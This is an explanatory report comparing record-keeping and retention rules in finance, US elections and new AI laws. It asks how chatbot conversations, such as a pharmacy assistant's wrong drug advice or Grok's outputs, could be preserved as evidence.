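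Qualifying researchers, including those at nonprofits, can ask a platform directly for data that is already public on its site. For non-public data, a researcher must first get approval from a national regulator, which then sends the platform a formal request. The detailed rules for non-public data took effect only on October 29, 2025. In principle, this access could help someone study posts that a platform had removed but still held, though it does not require the platform to keep them.

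The record on access to public data is longer, and X's is poor. On December 5, 2025, the Commission fined X €120 million for breaking the act. It found, among other things, that X put unnecessary barriers in researchers' way and that X's terms barred them from collecting public data independently. A few weeks later, Grok was posting millions of sexualized images. AlgorithmWatch, a nonprofit in Berlin, tried to study such images on the platform, but Marsh writes in *Sexualized images on X* that X blocked its research.

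Even full compliance with Article 40 of the EU's Digital Services Act would leave most AI conversations out of reach. A Grok reply on X is public data on a designated platform, but private chats aren't public, and many chatbots and deployers are too small for the article to cover. It also allows access only for research into risks to society, so a person harmed by a chatbot can't use it to get a transcript.

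## How record-keeping rules have worked in finance and elections

Outsiders can archive only what they can see, so a private chat usually lasts only as long as the user or the company chooses to keep it. US law requires stockbrokers and election officials to keep many of their records for a fixed time, and this duty applies before anyone knows which records will matter. By contrast, the order that stopped OpenAI from deleting chats came more than 16 months after The New York Times sued.

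Both duties are over 60 years old, so there is plenty of evidence about how people comply with them and get around them.

### What a broker must keep

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees US securities markets, issued Rule 17a-4 in 1948. It applies to broker-dealers, firms that trade stocks and other securities for customers or for themselves. About 3,300 are active, and the SEC estimates that each spends an average of 254 hours a year on the rule, according to PolicyRisk's *SEC Keeps Broker Record Rules Amid Fewer Firms* (2025).

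The minimum period depends on the kind of record. These examples come from eCFR's *Records to be preserved by certain exchange members, brokers and dealers*, which gives the rule's text as of July 2026:

| Record | Minimum period |
|---|---|
| Messages sent and received about the firm's business, including internal memos | 3 years |
| Daily records of trades, and ledgers | 6 years |
| Terms on which a customer opened an account | 6 years after the account closes |
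| Compliance manuals | 3 years after the firm stops using them |
| Reports on unusual activity in customers' accounts | 18 months |
| Articles of incorporation and minute books | The life of the firm |

Most of the records that brokers must keep are standard ones that any prudent business would keep anyway, according to the SEC's *3235-0279 Supporting Statement (2025 Extension)* (2025). Brokers need their trade records to settle accounts and answer complaints, while AI developers have less use for old chats.

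The rule also requires a broker that leaves the business to keep its records until their retention periods end. If an AI start-up fails, its logs may disappear with its servers.

Another provision lets a broker regenerate its reports on unusual activity when a regulator asks, instead of storing them. If the broker has changed its computer system in a way that affects a report, it must explain each change. If it can't reproduce the report, it must hand over the parameters it used at the time. AI developers face the same problem whenever they replace a model, but unlike brokers, they can't adequately substitute regenerating an answer for storing it.

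### Storage that nobody can overwrite

For 25 years the SEC required brokers with electronic archives to store records in a form that nobody could rewrite or erase. The industry calls this WORM, for "write once, read many". In October 2022 the SEC adopted an alternative, which its chair explained in *Statement on Final Rule Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements*. According to Dechert's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Rule 17a-4 Electronic Recordkeeping Requirement* (2022), WORM storage did not suit the constantly updated systems that many brokers used.

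Under the alternative, a broker may change a record if its system keeps a complete, time-stamped audit trail. The trail must show every change and deletion, when each happened and, where applicable, who made it. It must also contain enough information to re-create the original record.

If a clerk changes a customer's order from 500 shares to 50 at 3:14 p.m., WORM storage keeps the original record and adds the correction as a second one. A system with an audit trail can overwrite the 500 with 50, but it must show who made the change and when, and be able to restore the original.

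The audit trail in the SEC's electronic recordkeeping rule for broker-dealers has to cover the final daily record of trades but not each update during the day, according to WilmerHale's *SEC Adopts Amendments to Electronic Recordkeeping Requirements for Broker-Dealers* (2022). A similar rule for chatbots would have to cover every branch of a conversation, because keeping only the final branch would lose a dangerous reply that the user had replaced by regenerating it.

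In either case, the broker or a company it hires runs the archive, so an administrator with enough access might be able to falsify a record and its audit trail together. The rule relies mainly on people to prevent this. A senior executive or an independent third party must sign a promise to give regulators access, and companies that store records for brokers must file promises of their own. The SEC has "rarely – if ever" used a storage company to reach a broker's records, according to the industry letter quoted in InvestmentNews' *SIFMA urges SEC to modernize recordkeeping rules for broker-dealers and RIAs*. SIFMA, the securities industry's trade group, wants to drop that requirement, so it has a reason to play down its value. The power can still discourage brokers from stalling, even if regulators seldom use it.

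### Messages that never reached the archive

Secure storage protects only the records that enter it. In December 2021 the SEC fined J.P. Morgan Securities $125 million because the firm had not kept business messages that employees, including managers, had sent by text, WhatsApp and personal email. Regulators call these off-channel communications.

The SEC (2024) reported that by November 2024 it had charged more than 100 firms in similar cases and imposed over $2 billion in penalties. More than 70 of those firms were charged in fiscal 2024, with over $600 million in penalties. In April 2026 the SEC (2026) reported 95 actions and $2.3 billion in penalties since fiscal 2022, or about $24 million per action. One action can cover several related firms, which is probably why the firms outnumber the actions.

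Most of these companies had compliance departments and regular inspections, and the rule was decades old. Their archives may have worked perfectly on the email they received. But staff used another app, so the firms' records were intact but incomplete.

The penalties don't measure what share of business messages went missing. The SEC chose which firms to investigate and charged investment advisers and credit rating agencies as well as brokers. A firm that archived 99% of its messages could still have paid a large fine for the rest.

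In April 2026 the SEC, under its present leadership, wrote that the cases had "identified no direct investor harm" and called them a misallocation of resources. SIFMA (2025) had similarly complained that the settlements mostly revealed no violations beyond the record-keeping ones. Less than two years before its 2026 statement, under different leadership, the SEC had called the same requirements "essential to investor protection and well-functioning markets".

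Finding no harm is weak evidence that none occurred when the missing messages are where it would appear. According to the SEC's order against J.P. Morgan, the firm had often failed to search employees' personal devices when it answered requests in other investigations, so some of those investigations may have missed something. But the firms recovered many messages from employees' phones during the crackdown, and if those had been full of fraud, the SEC would presumably have brought fraud charges. The cases show that gaps were common, but not that they hid much wrongdoing.

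Part of the trouble was the rule's vague scope. It covers messages relating to a firm's "business as such", a phrase that has been in the rule since 1961 without a definition, according to Sidley's *What to Expect in SEC Rulemaking*. It is unclear whether a message like "call me" counts. The SEC put changes to its record-keeping rules on its agenda for October 2026, according to ThinkAdvisor's *Will the SEC Scrap This Vague Texting Rule?* (2026), but no proposal seems to have appeared by early December. A law requiring AI companies to keep "safety-relevant" chats would create the same uncertainty, and a cautious company would keep everything.

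### A broker's prompts and outputs

Brokers now have to apply these rules to AI. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that inspects brokers under the SEC's supervision, reminded them in June 2024 that its rules apply to generative AI as they do to any other technology. In its 2026 oversight report, published in December 2025, FINRA suggested that firms monitoring these tools could store logs of prompts and outputs, and track which model version they used and when. The report does not create new requirements.

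Rule 17a-4 already covers some AI outputs. If a broker's chatbot answers a customer's question about her account, the firm has sent a business message and should keep it for three years. It is less clear whether the rule covers an employee's request that a model summarize a research paper, because the rule applies to communications that a firm sends and receives, and a prompt typed into software may be neither. A firm that follows FINRA's suggestion and logs all prompts doesn't need to settle this question for each one.

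If an employee does client work in a personal ChatGPT account, the firm's archive will not contain the conversations, just as it will not contain texts sent to a client from a personal phone.

### The flash crash and the Consolidated Audit Trail

On May 6, 2010, the Dow Jones index of big US companies dropped by around 9% in under an hour and then recovered most of the loss. Regulators needed to know who had sold what and in which order. The SEC and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission published their joint report at the end of September, almost five months later.

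The evidence was scattered among exchanges, brokers and clearing agencies. Combining such sources was slow and prone to error, according to the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026). The sources used different formats, and some had no field in common, such as an order number, that would let investigators match two records of the same order.

The Consolidated Audit Trail, or CAT, is meant to solve this. It collects the history of each order for US-listed stocks and options, from when a broker receives it, through any changes, until it is canceled or executed, and links the steps across firms. The SEC proposed the rule on May 26, 2010, 20 days after the flash crash and four months before the joint account of the crash. Work on such a long technical rule must have started earlier, so CFO Brew's *SEC eliminates collection of names, addresses from Consolidated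 Audit Trail* (2025) is only partly right to describe the system as formed in the wake of the crash. The crash and its slow reconstruction made the case for the rule much easier to win.

Building the system took far longer than the investigation. The SEC adopted its rule in 2012 and approved the exchanges' plan in 2016. The exchanges reported that the CAT was fully in place in July 2024, 14 years after the crash. The CAT doesn't cover futures, so even now it would not contain the order at the center of the 2010 account, a large automated sale of stock-index futures. A log of an AI agent's behavior can have the same kind of gap if it records what happened in the developer's own systems but not what outside tools did.

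In 2016 the SEC expected the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) to cost about $55.8 million a year to run. The exchanges' first budget for 2025 was over $248 million. Cuts brought the 2026 budget down to about $156 million, still nearly three times the estimate. Much of the increase came from volume. The plan was based on about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the system took in 154 trillion events in 2024. If a record and an event are roughly the same thing, the expected cost was about $3.80 per million, and the 2025 budget works out to about $1.60 per million at 2024 volume.

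The original plan also created a privacy risk, because it would have put customers' names, addresses, birth dates and social security numbers in the same place as their trades. In 2020 the SEC exempted firms from reporting social security numbers, full birth dates and account numbers. In February 2025 it extended the exemption to the names, addresses and birth years of individual Americans. Someone who broke into the database could have used those details to impersonate customers and get into their accounts, according to Markets Media's *SEC Removes Personally Identifiable Information from CAT* (2025). The SEC's *Order Approving an Amendment to the National Market System Plan* (2026), issued that January, made these changes part of the plan and let the exchanges delete the personal details they had already collected.

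Brokers still had to report a transformed social security number, according to Katten's *SEC Grants Further Relief From Including Personally Identifiable Information in CAT Reporting*. This code lets regulators see that the same person placed orders through three brokers, without revealing who the person is. To get the name, they must ask a broker through an older system. This adds a step to an investigation, but a thief who stole the central database would get much less personal information.

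In March 2026 the SEC allowed the deletion of Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) data more than three years old to save money, according to Markets Media's *SEC Deletes CAT Data Older than Three Years* (2026). In November it proposed to take over the CAT from the 29 exchanges and associations responsible for it and to have Congress fund it, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). Comments on the proposal are due by January 25, 2027.

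The proposal would also require firms to keep most of the clocks that time their trades within 50 milliseconds of federal time, and to store proof of this for three years. Without matching clocks, investigators can't tell which of two events came first. The same problem would arise with the pharmacy's ibuprofen answer, because the pharmacy, the model's developer and the drug database each keep a log. If the clocks disagree by a few seconds and the logs share no request number, an investigator may not be able to tell which lookup went with which answer.

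### The 22-month rule and a wiped server

In 1960, Congress required election officials to keep, for 22 months, all records relating to registration and other steps needed to vote in an election for federal office. Some officials in the South had kept Black citizens from registering to vote and then withheld the records that could have proved it. Officials who willfully fail to keep the records can face a fine of up to $1,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The same penalties apply to anyone, official or not, who willfully destroys or alters the records. The US attorney general can demand to inspect them.

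The law does not mention computers. Justice Department guidance from 2021 reads it as covering ballots and electronic records too.

Eight months after the 2016 presidential election, staff at Kennesaw State University erased a university server used in preparing Georgia's elections. In August 2016 a security researcher, Logan Lamb, had found that anyone on the internet could download millions of voters' registration records and election workers' passwords from it. After a colleague of his found in March 2017 that the server was still exposed, the FBI took it, copied it and returned it.

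On July 3, 2017, a group of voters and activists sued to stop Georgia from using its touchscreen voting machines, which produced no paper record. Four days later, staff at Kennesaw State University wiped a server used to run the state's elections. In August, as the case moved to federal court, they erased a backup as well. The Associated Press first reported the erasures that October. The university said wiping the server was standard procedure for a machine it planned to reuse. The secretary of state's office initially accused the university of gross incompetence but later concluded that it had followed normal practice.

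Both explanations are possible, since organizations do wipe old machines and the staff knew the FBI had a copy. But even if the wiping was routine, the procedure was poor because it allowed evidence to be erased four days after a lawsuit began. It is unclear whether the wiping also broke the 22-month rule, because the server held registration data and election files rather than ballots.

Some evidence survived because a separate institution, the FBI, had a copy of the server. Lamb examined the copy for the plaintiffs and reported in January 2020 that someone appeared to have broken into the server in December 2014. But the copy was incomplete because the FBI had arrived late. The access logs went back only to November 10, 2016, two days after the presidential election, so nobody could use them to tell what an intruder had done before then.

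### Paper that software cannot change

Paperless voting machines stored a voter's choice only as data written by software. If the software recorded the choice incorrectly, every later count would repeat the mistake. In 2006, Ronald Rivest and John Wack introduced the term "software-independent" for voting systems that avoid this problem, meaning that an undetected error in the software can't cause an undetectable change in the outcome.

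A scanner may misread a paper ballot, but it can't change the marks the voter made, and people can recount the ballots by hand. Nearly all US voters now use paper.

A ballot that a machine prints is weaker evidence than one the voter marks by hand, because the software may have printed the wrong name. In *Can Voters Detect Malicious Manipulation of Ballot Marking Devices?* (2020), Bernhard and colleagues held a mock election in which the machine changed one choice on every printout. Without prompting, only 40% of participants looked over the printout, and 6.6% told a poll worker about the error. A record is much less valuable if the people who could have checked it didn't. Most chatbot users would presumably be no more careful about checking a receipt for each conversation.

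Before the 2020 election, Georgia replaced its paperless voting machines, which left no ballots that officials could recount. After the election, officials counted about five million presidential ballots by hand. They confirmed the winner and found roughly 2,600 ballots in Floyd County that they had missed in the first count.

### Checking an election with 310 ballots

A risk-limiting audit can usually check an election result without counting every ballot by hand. It examines a random sample of ballots and continues until there is strong evidence that the reported winner won. If that evidence doesn't appear, the audit becomes a full hand count, which replaces the reported result. Colorado ran the first statewide risk-limiting audit in 2017.

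The risk limit is the largest chance that the audit will fail to correct a wrong outcome. With a 5% limit, if the machine count gave the wrong winner, there is at least a 95% chance that the audit will lead to a full hand count and correct the mistake. This doesn't mean there is a 95% chance that the reported winner won.

In a ballot-comparison audit, people compare each sampled paper ballot with the machine's record of that ballot. Suppose the machines count 100,000 ballots and report that Alice beat Bob by 51,000 votes to 49,000. If Alice didn't win, errors must account for her entire 2,000-vote lead. One misread ballot can add at most two votes to that lead, which happens when the machine gives Alice a vote that belongs to Bob. So the machines must have misread at least 1,000 ballots, or 1% of the total.

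If at least 1% of ballots are wrong, the chance that $n$ random draws miss all of them is at most $0.99^n$. This limit falls below 5% at 299 draws.

Under this simple rule, one ballot wrongly switched from Bob to Alice would force a full hand count. The statistician Philip Stark's method allows for a few errors in exchange for a slightly larger sample. If the auditors find no errors, the number of ballots they need is

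$$n = \frac{\ln \alpha}{\ln\left(1 - \dfrac{m}{2\gamma}\right)}$$

Here $\alpha$ is the risk limit, $m$ is the margin as a share of all ballots cast, and $\gamma$ is the allowance for errors, commonly 1.03905. With $\alpha = 0.05$ and $m = 0.02$:

$$n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 0.02/2.0781)} \approx 310$$

If the sample includes one blank ballot that the machine counted for Alice, the auditors need to check about 380 ballots in all. If it instead includes one vote for Bob that the machine counted for Alice, they need to check about 650.

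The calculation assumes that each random draw is equally likely to select any ballot and that auditors can match each selected ballot to its machine record. The machine records' totals must show the reported winner, and officials must finalize the records before anyone knows which ballots the auditors will draw. The paper ballots must also be complete and show what voters chose, because an audit of tampered ballots would confirm the tampered result.

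The formula doesn't include the total number of ballots, so a county with 100,000 ballots and a state with five million need the same sample size if the margin is the same.

Election auditors can check far fewer paper ballots when they can match each one to its machine record. Without that match, they need a random sample of around 15,000 ballots on average when the margin is 2%. In Georgia in 2020, the margin was about a quarter of a percent. A comparison audit, which checks each sampled ballot against its machine record, would have needed two or three thousand ballots, but the state could not match ballots to records. A sample without matching would have needed about a million, so officials counted every ballot.

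### A record without the voter's name

Election officials do all this without recording how any named person voted. They keep the poll book, which lists who voted, separate from the ballots, which show the votes without identifying the voters.

With mail ballots, officials first check the signature on the outer envelope and mark the person as having voted. They then separate the ballot from the envelope and mix it with others before a scanner reads it. Some scanners print a number on the ballot that connects the paper to the machine's record but not to the voter.

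Officials can also compare the two lists to test whether the records are complete, a simple check that few other systems offer. If the poll book shows 812 voters and the box holds 809 ballots, they know that ballots are missing or someone miscounted, although they can't tell which voters are affected.

Separating ballots from voters' identities doesn't always keep votes secret. Ballots protect people well partly because thousands of them are identical, but if only one person in a small precinct cast a particular kind of ballot, publishing the results by precinct reveals that person's vote. *The Still Secret Ballot* (Kuriwaki, Lewis and Morse, 2023) found that releasing every anonymous ballot record from the 2020 election in Maricopa County, Arizona, would reveal a vote choice for 0.17% of voters, compared with 0.05% under the county's existing way of reporting totals.

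### What carries over to AI

A broker's chatbot and a pharmacy's chatbot can run on the same model but face different record-keeping rules. If the broker's chatbot gives a customer bad advice about her savings, the firm must keep the exchange for three years. If the pharmacy's chatbot tells her that ibuprofen is safe with a blood thinner, a mistake that could kill her, the record could be gone in 30 days unless a health-records law or one of the newer AI-specific logging laws covers it. The best argument for extending the brokers' rule to AI is that her need for evidence depends on what happened to her, not on which industry the company is in.

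Cost is a weaker objection to preserving AI conversations than it first appears. The Consolidated Audit Trail took in about 600 billion events per trading day in 2024, while the newspapers suing OpenAI count tens of billions of ChatGPT conversations over more than two years. The comparison is rough, because a conversation is far longer than a trade report and needs more protection. But OpenAI already keeps most chats until the user deletes them, and a few developers handle most of the world's chats, compared with 3,300 brokers in finance.

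Record-keeping rules would be much harder to enforce for AI systems than in finance. Brokers need licenses, inspectors visit, and regulators can put a firm out of business, yet staff at more than 100 firms still used unapproved apps. No equivalent inspector visits a shop that adds a chatbot to its website. When someone runs a freely downloadable model on a laptop, there is no operator on whom the law could place the duty to keep records.

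The best argument against the analogy is that an archive of chats would hold users' private disclosures. People tell chatbots about illnesses, affairs and thoughts of suicide, whereas a broker's files mostly record professionals doing their jobs, and customers expect the firm to keep their orders. A rule to keep every chat for three years would turn the kind of retention that the preservation order imposed on ChatGPT users for a few months in 2025 into a standing requirement. The brokers' rule is therefore a good model for companies that use AI to advise customers on matters such as money or medicine, where customers already expect a file, but a poor one for general consumer chatbots.

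The secret ballot protects privacy by destroying the link between the person and the record, but the pharmacy's customer needs that link to show what the assistant told *her*. The CAT's arrangement suits her better, because it stores a code centrally and leaves the name with the broker until someone has a reason to ask for it. It would protect chat users less than it protects investors, because people often identify themselves in the text of a chat, while a list of trades reveals little about who made them.

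Sampling, as used in election audits, would only partly work for AI transcripts. It works for elections because errors must be common to change the winner. Random checks of a transcript log could likewise show whether a company had altered 1% of its records. But a lawsuit may depend on one transcript, and to have a 95% chance of finding a single altered record among ten billion, auditors would have to check 9.5 billion of them. They would also need something to compare each record with, as election auditors have with paper ballots. For a chat log, someone outside the company would have to hold a copy or a fingerprint.

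Chat logs also have no equivalent of a poll book, so an outsider who receives a million transcripts usually can't tell whether any are missing. Businesses that reach a model through an API may be able to use their bills as a partial substitute, since developers generally charge by the token. If a developer billed the pharmacy for 40 million tokens in March but its log for that month contains only 38 million, some of the pharmacy's chats are missing.

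## What AI laws require companies to log and keep

A securities rule written decades before chatbots existed requires a broker to keep its chatbot's answers to customers. Lawmakers have since passed laws with record-keeping requirements specifically for AI, but few of these requirements cover what a system told someone. Most call for event logs, safety documents or reports of serious incidents. The pharmacy and its model's developer could usually comply with all of these laws and still delete the ibuprofen answer within a month.

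A law requiring companies to keep records doesn't prove that they keep them, as the brokers' missing messages showed. Most of the AI requirements are too new to have any comparable history of enforcement.

| Law | Who has the duty | What they must keep or report | How long, or how soon | Who can look | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Sellers and professional users of high-risk systems | Event logs | At least 6 months | Regulators | Up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
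| California employment rules | Employers with at least five staff | Data that an automated system used or produced | 4 years | State civil rights agency; parties to a lawsuit | No set fine |
| China's labeling rules | Services that supply AI content without a visible label | Logs, including who received the content | At least 6 months | Government regulators | Set by other laws |
| California's SB 53 | Developers of the most powerful models | Unredacted safety documents; incident reports | 5 years; 15 days | State officials | Up to $1 million for failing to publish or report |
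| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers of such models | Safety frameworks; incident reports | 72 hours for incidents | State officials | Up to $1 million for a first violation |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Operators of "high-impact" AI | Documents showing their safety measures | Not fixed in the act | Science ministry | Up to 30 million won (about $20,000) for defying a corrective order |

### The EU's six-month minimum

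The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires logs only for high-risk systems. Annex III lists uses that make a system high-risk, including hiring, education, credit scoring and law enforcement. Annex I covers AI in products that must already pass an outside safety assessment, such as many medical devices.

The act splits the duties between a "provider", which sells the finished system under its own name, and a "deployer", which uses it at work. If a software firm builds a hiring tool on a model rented from OpenAI, the firm, not OpenAI, is the tool's provider.

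Under Article 12, a high-risk system must "technically allow for the automatic recording of events" throughout its life. The logs must help people spot risks and major changes to the system, and monitor it in use. The act sets minimum contents for only one kind of system, remote biometric identification, such as a camera network that compares faces in a crowd with a police list. According to Future of Life Institute's *Article 12*, part of an annotated copy of the act by a nonprofit, these logs must contain:

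- when each use started and ended
- the database that the system searched
- the input data that led to a match
- the people who verified the result

Even this list doesn't require anyone to keep a picture that produced no match, such as one of a missing child whom the system failed to recognize.

For all other high-risk systems, the provider decides which events are relevant. Technical standards should eventually give more detail, but they are late. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the AI Act in July, attributes a compliance burden "heavier than expected" partly to this delay.

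Article 19 requires providers to keep the logs for at least six months, and Article 26(6) sets the same minimum for deployers. Both duties cover only logs under the company's control. If the hiring tool runs on the vendor's servers, the employer may have almost nothing to keep. Other laws, particularly on data protection, can override both duties.

*Article 26* requires logs to be kept for at least six months, and for a period "appropriate to the intended purpose" of the system. For a hiring tool in Germany, six months should be enough, because a rejected applicant usually has two months to claim compensation for discrimination. In France the limit is five years, so the appropriate period is arguably much longer than six months. But the act doesn't say so, and a vendor that deletes its logs after six months will have a reasonable defense.

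None of this applies yet. The duties for Annex III systems were due to begin in August 2026, but the July amendments, known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them to December 2, 2027. The duties for AI in Annex I products begin on August 2, 2028. Older guides that say European employers must already keep these logs are out of date.

According to Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the amendments also exempt high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, until their design changes significantly. A vendor that launches a hiring tool in November 2027 could therefore sell it for years without the required logs. Replacing the underlying model would probably count as a significant change, but the vendor could dispute that. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not they change.

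The amendments moved AI in machinery out of the full high-risk regime, and the European Commission must write the log-keeping duties into machinery law instead, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, Articles 2 and 3*.

### A hiring tool and a general chatbot

Suppose a company in Lyon uses a new AI tool in 2028 to rank 400 applicants for a job. A 58-year-old woman comes 212th and suspects that the tool ranked her lower because of her age.

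A sensible vendor would log the time, the application number, the software version, the score and any change a recruiter made to the ranking. Article 12 doesn't clearly require the vendor to log the applicant's résumé as the model received it, the hidden instructions or the model's written reasons for the score. An expert with the scores and the applicants' ages could test whether older people did worse overall. But the event log alone wouldn't show whether the year on her diploma lowered her own score. To test that, the expert would need to change the year and run the same résumé again with the same model and instructions.

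She also has no right under the AI Act to see the logs. The vendor must give regulators access if they make a reasoned request. Public bodies that enforce equality law used to have the power to ask companies directly for records kept under the act. Since July they must ask the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that enforces the act, to request the records from the company. This probably adds some weeks, and the logs may be only six months from deletion when the process starts.

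If the vendor keeps no logs, it risks the fine in the table. Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers* lists log-keeping among the provider duties, and Future of Life Institute's *Chapter XII* attaches the fine to those duties. The maximum fine is the higher of the two figures for large companies and the lower for small ones, so a small vendor with €2 million in turnover would face at most €60,000.

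Article 12 doesn't require logging for a general chatbot such as ChatGPT, because its maker doesn't offer it for a high-risk purpose. The chatbot must tell people they are talking to an AI system, but the act doesn't require anyone to record what it tells them. How long the transcript survives depends on the company's retention period and on privacy law. The same would apply to the pharmacy's assistant unless it counted as a medical device that needs an outside assessment.

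The two cases can overlap. A recruiter might paste 400 résumés into a general chatbot and ask for a ranking. By using the chatbot for a high-risk purpose that its maker never intended, the employer may become the system's "provider", with all of a provider's duties, including logging. It would then be responsible for building a logging system on servers it doesn't run, which it can't do. Under the amended Article 25, the chatbot's maker doesn't have to help if it clearly specified that nobody may turn its product into a high-risk system. The transcript might survive in the recruiter's account, but this isn't guaranteed.

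### California's four years and China's six months

California comes closest to requiring the full record of an AI decision. Its Civil Rights Council, which writes the state's employment discrimination rules, extended them to automated decision systems effective October 1, 2025. Employers must keep "automated-decision system data" for four years after making the record or the decision, whichever is later. If someone files a complaint, the employer must keep the relevant records until the case is over.

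The data includes anything the system used or produced, such as information about applicants and the resulting decisions, as well as data used to customize the system for a particular employer. If the company in Lyon were in Los Angeles, it would have to keep the woman's résumé and her score, and arguably the hidden instructions too. The expert could then rerun her application if the model were still available, which is doubtful after four years.

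California requires the employer to keep the records, although a vendor often holds the data. An employer that never asked for a copy may find out during a lawsuit that the vendor deleted the data. There is no set fine for failing to keep employment records, but the failure is itself an unlawful practice under state law, and a judge could penalize the employer for lost evidence.

China's log rule is meant to trace people who spread AI content, and does much less for people misled by a chatbot. The country's labeling measures took effect on September 1, 2025, and require AI services to label the text, images, audio and video they generate. Some labels are visible, and others are in the file's metadata and identify the service. A user can ask for content without the visible label. The service may agree if its terms make the user responsible for labeling, but it must then keep logs for at least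 six months, including information about who received the content.

If someone posts an unlabeled fake video of a factory fire, those logs could help the authorities find out who requested it. The measures don't clearly require the service to keep the prompt or the video. China's Cybersecurity Law separately requires network operators to keep logs of system operation and security events for at least six months, but those logs don't have to include conversations either.

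### Test results and incident reports

The newer US laws on frontier models, the most powerful general-purpose ones, mainly address catastrophic risks. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and all frontier developers to publish a report when they release a new model. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details from these documents, but must keep the unredacted information for five years. That information helps an investigator check what the company knew about a model before its release, but not what the model later said to a customer.

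A developer must also report a critical safety incident to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report must include the date, a short description and the reason the incident qualifies. It doesn't have to include a transcript, and the public can't obtain the report through a records request. Wrong advice about ibuprofen wouldn't normally qualify, because the law defines catastrophic risk as a danger of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident.

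New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident, which is shorter than the usual deadline. The version that state legislators passed in June 2025 would also have required developers to keep details of their safety tests for as long as they deployed the model, plus five years. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to SB 53. The amended act mainly requires developers to publish frameworks and report incidents.

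Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is similar but also requires yearly independent audits from 2028, the first such requirement in any state, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Audits improve on self-reporting, but an auditor checking in December how a model behaved in March will find few API transcripts if the developer deletes them after 30 days.

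South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 22, 2026, requires companies that offer high-impact AI in areas such as medicine, hiring and lending to manage its risks, arrange human oversight and keep documents that prove they did so. A hospital's AI supplier would need to keep a record of its safety checks, but not necessarily of the AI's result for each patient. The government has said it will not impose fines for at least the first year.

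The EU, too, requires companies to keep test results longer than logs. A provider must keep a high-risk system's technical documentation, including dated and signed test reports, for ten years after the system goes on the market, which is 20 times the minimum for logs. One reason is that test reports contain far less personal data. An investigator in 2035 may therefore be able to read the Lyon hiring tool's laboratory test results but find no record of how it ranked any applicant.

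The AI Act's incident rule includes one useful protection for evidence. After a serious incident, the provider must inform the authorities before changing the system in any way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes. Test reports and incident notices don't preserve the system, and a description of a failure doesn't help an investigator if the system that failed is gone.

### The order to keep Grok's records

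Regulators can also order a company to keep records that no standing rule covers. On January 8, 2026, as complaints about Grok's sexualized images spread, the European Commission announced that X must keep all internal documents and data relating to Grok until the end of the year (GDN Online, *EU Commission has ordered X to retain all Grok documents*).

The Commission could order X to retain documents about Grok without finding that X had broken the law. It had not opened an investigation into Grok, and The Brussels Times' *European Commission orders X to retain all documents relating to Grok* described the order as preventive. CADE's *European Commission orders X to retain internal records on AI chatbot Grok* says the Commission acted under the Digital Services Act (DSA). The basis was almost certainly Article 72, reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 4 (Art. 49 — 88)*, which lets the Commission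 make a very large platform retain all documents the Commission considers necessary for checking compliance. A platform that disobeys can be fined up to 1% of its yearly worldwide turnover.

The order covers "all internal documents and data," which should include engineers' messages and risk assessments and, read literally, also includes the prompts and images. The Commission has not published the order, so outsiders can't tell whether X interprets it to include the prompts and images.

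It is also unclear whether the order covers Grok's separate app and website, where users made images that never appeared on X. The DSA's risk duties cover a designated platform and its "related systems", but CREATe, a copyright research center in Glasgow, points out that the act doesn't define that term. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, argues that each of Grok's three variants is either part of X or a related system. X evidently took a narrower view, since none of its three yearly risk reports mentioned Grok. If X applied the same view to the retention order, the most explicit images may not be covered.

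There may also have been a gap between retention orders. The Commission presented the January 2026 order as an extension of one from January 17, 2025, which required X to preserve documents about future changes to its algorithms. The earlier order ran until December 31, 2025, according to eucrim's *Overview of the Latest Developments on the DSA*. If the extension took effect only when it was announced, X was under no retention order in the first week of January, when Grok was making hundreds of thousands of sexualized images a day. The 2025 order may not have covered those images anyway, because it dealt with how X recommends posts.

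A retention order can't recover data that a company has already erased. If a user deleted a Grok chat on December 1, xAI's 30-day period had run out by the time of the announcement. The hateful posts of July 2025 were six months old by then, and any logs that xAI had not kept for its own reasons were gone. The order also can't preserve records that were never made, so if xAI never logged which user posts its faulty code fed to Grok that July, X had nothing to retain. The order was much better timed for the images, because the surge had begun only about two weeks earlier and many of the underlying logs probably still existed.

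On January 26 the European Commission opened a formal investigation into whether X had assessed and reduced the risks of adding Grok to its platform, according to its *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026). The Commission's list of enforcement actions, updated on November 6, shows no preliminary findings on Grok. It shows that the Commission accepted an action plan from X in July, but that plan responded to the earlier €120 million fine, according to the German news report *EU-Verfahren* (2026). On December 3 Vergnolle still described the Grok investigation as undecided.

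The retention order is due to expire on December 31. If the Commission lets it lapse while the case is still open, X could lawfully delete anything it has no other duty to keep. The Commission extended the previous order in a similar situation, so it will probably extend this one too.

Two changes this year widened the power to issue such orders. On August 31 the Commission designated ChatGPT a very large search engine, which brings OpenAI under Article 72. The AI Act amendments also let the AI Office, the part of the Commission that enforces the act, order an operator to retain "all data and documents" the office considers necessary to check compliance. That wording suits AI better than Article 72's, which mentions only documents. The new power covers most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, such as Claude, and AI built into very large platforms. Ignoring an order can cost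 an operator up to €15 million or 3% of turnover.

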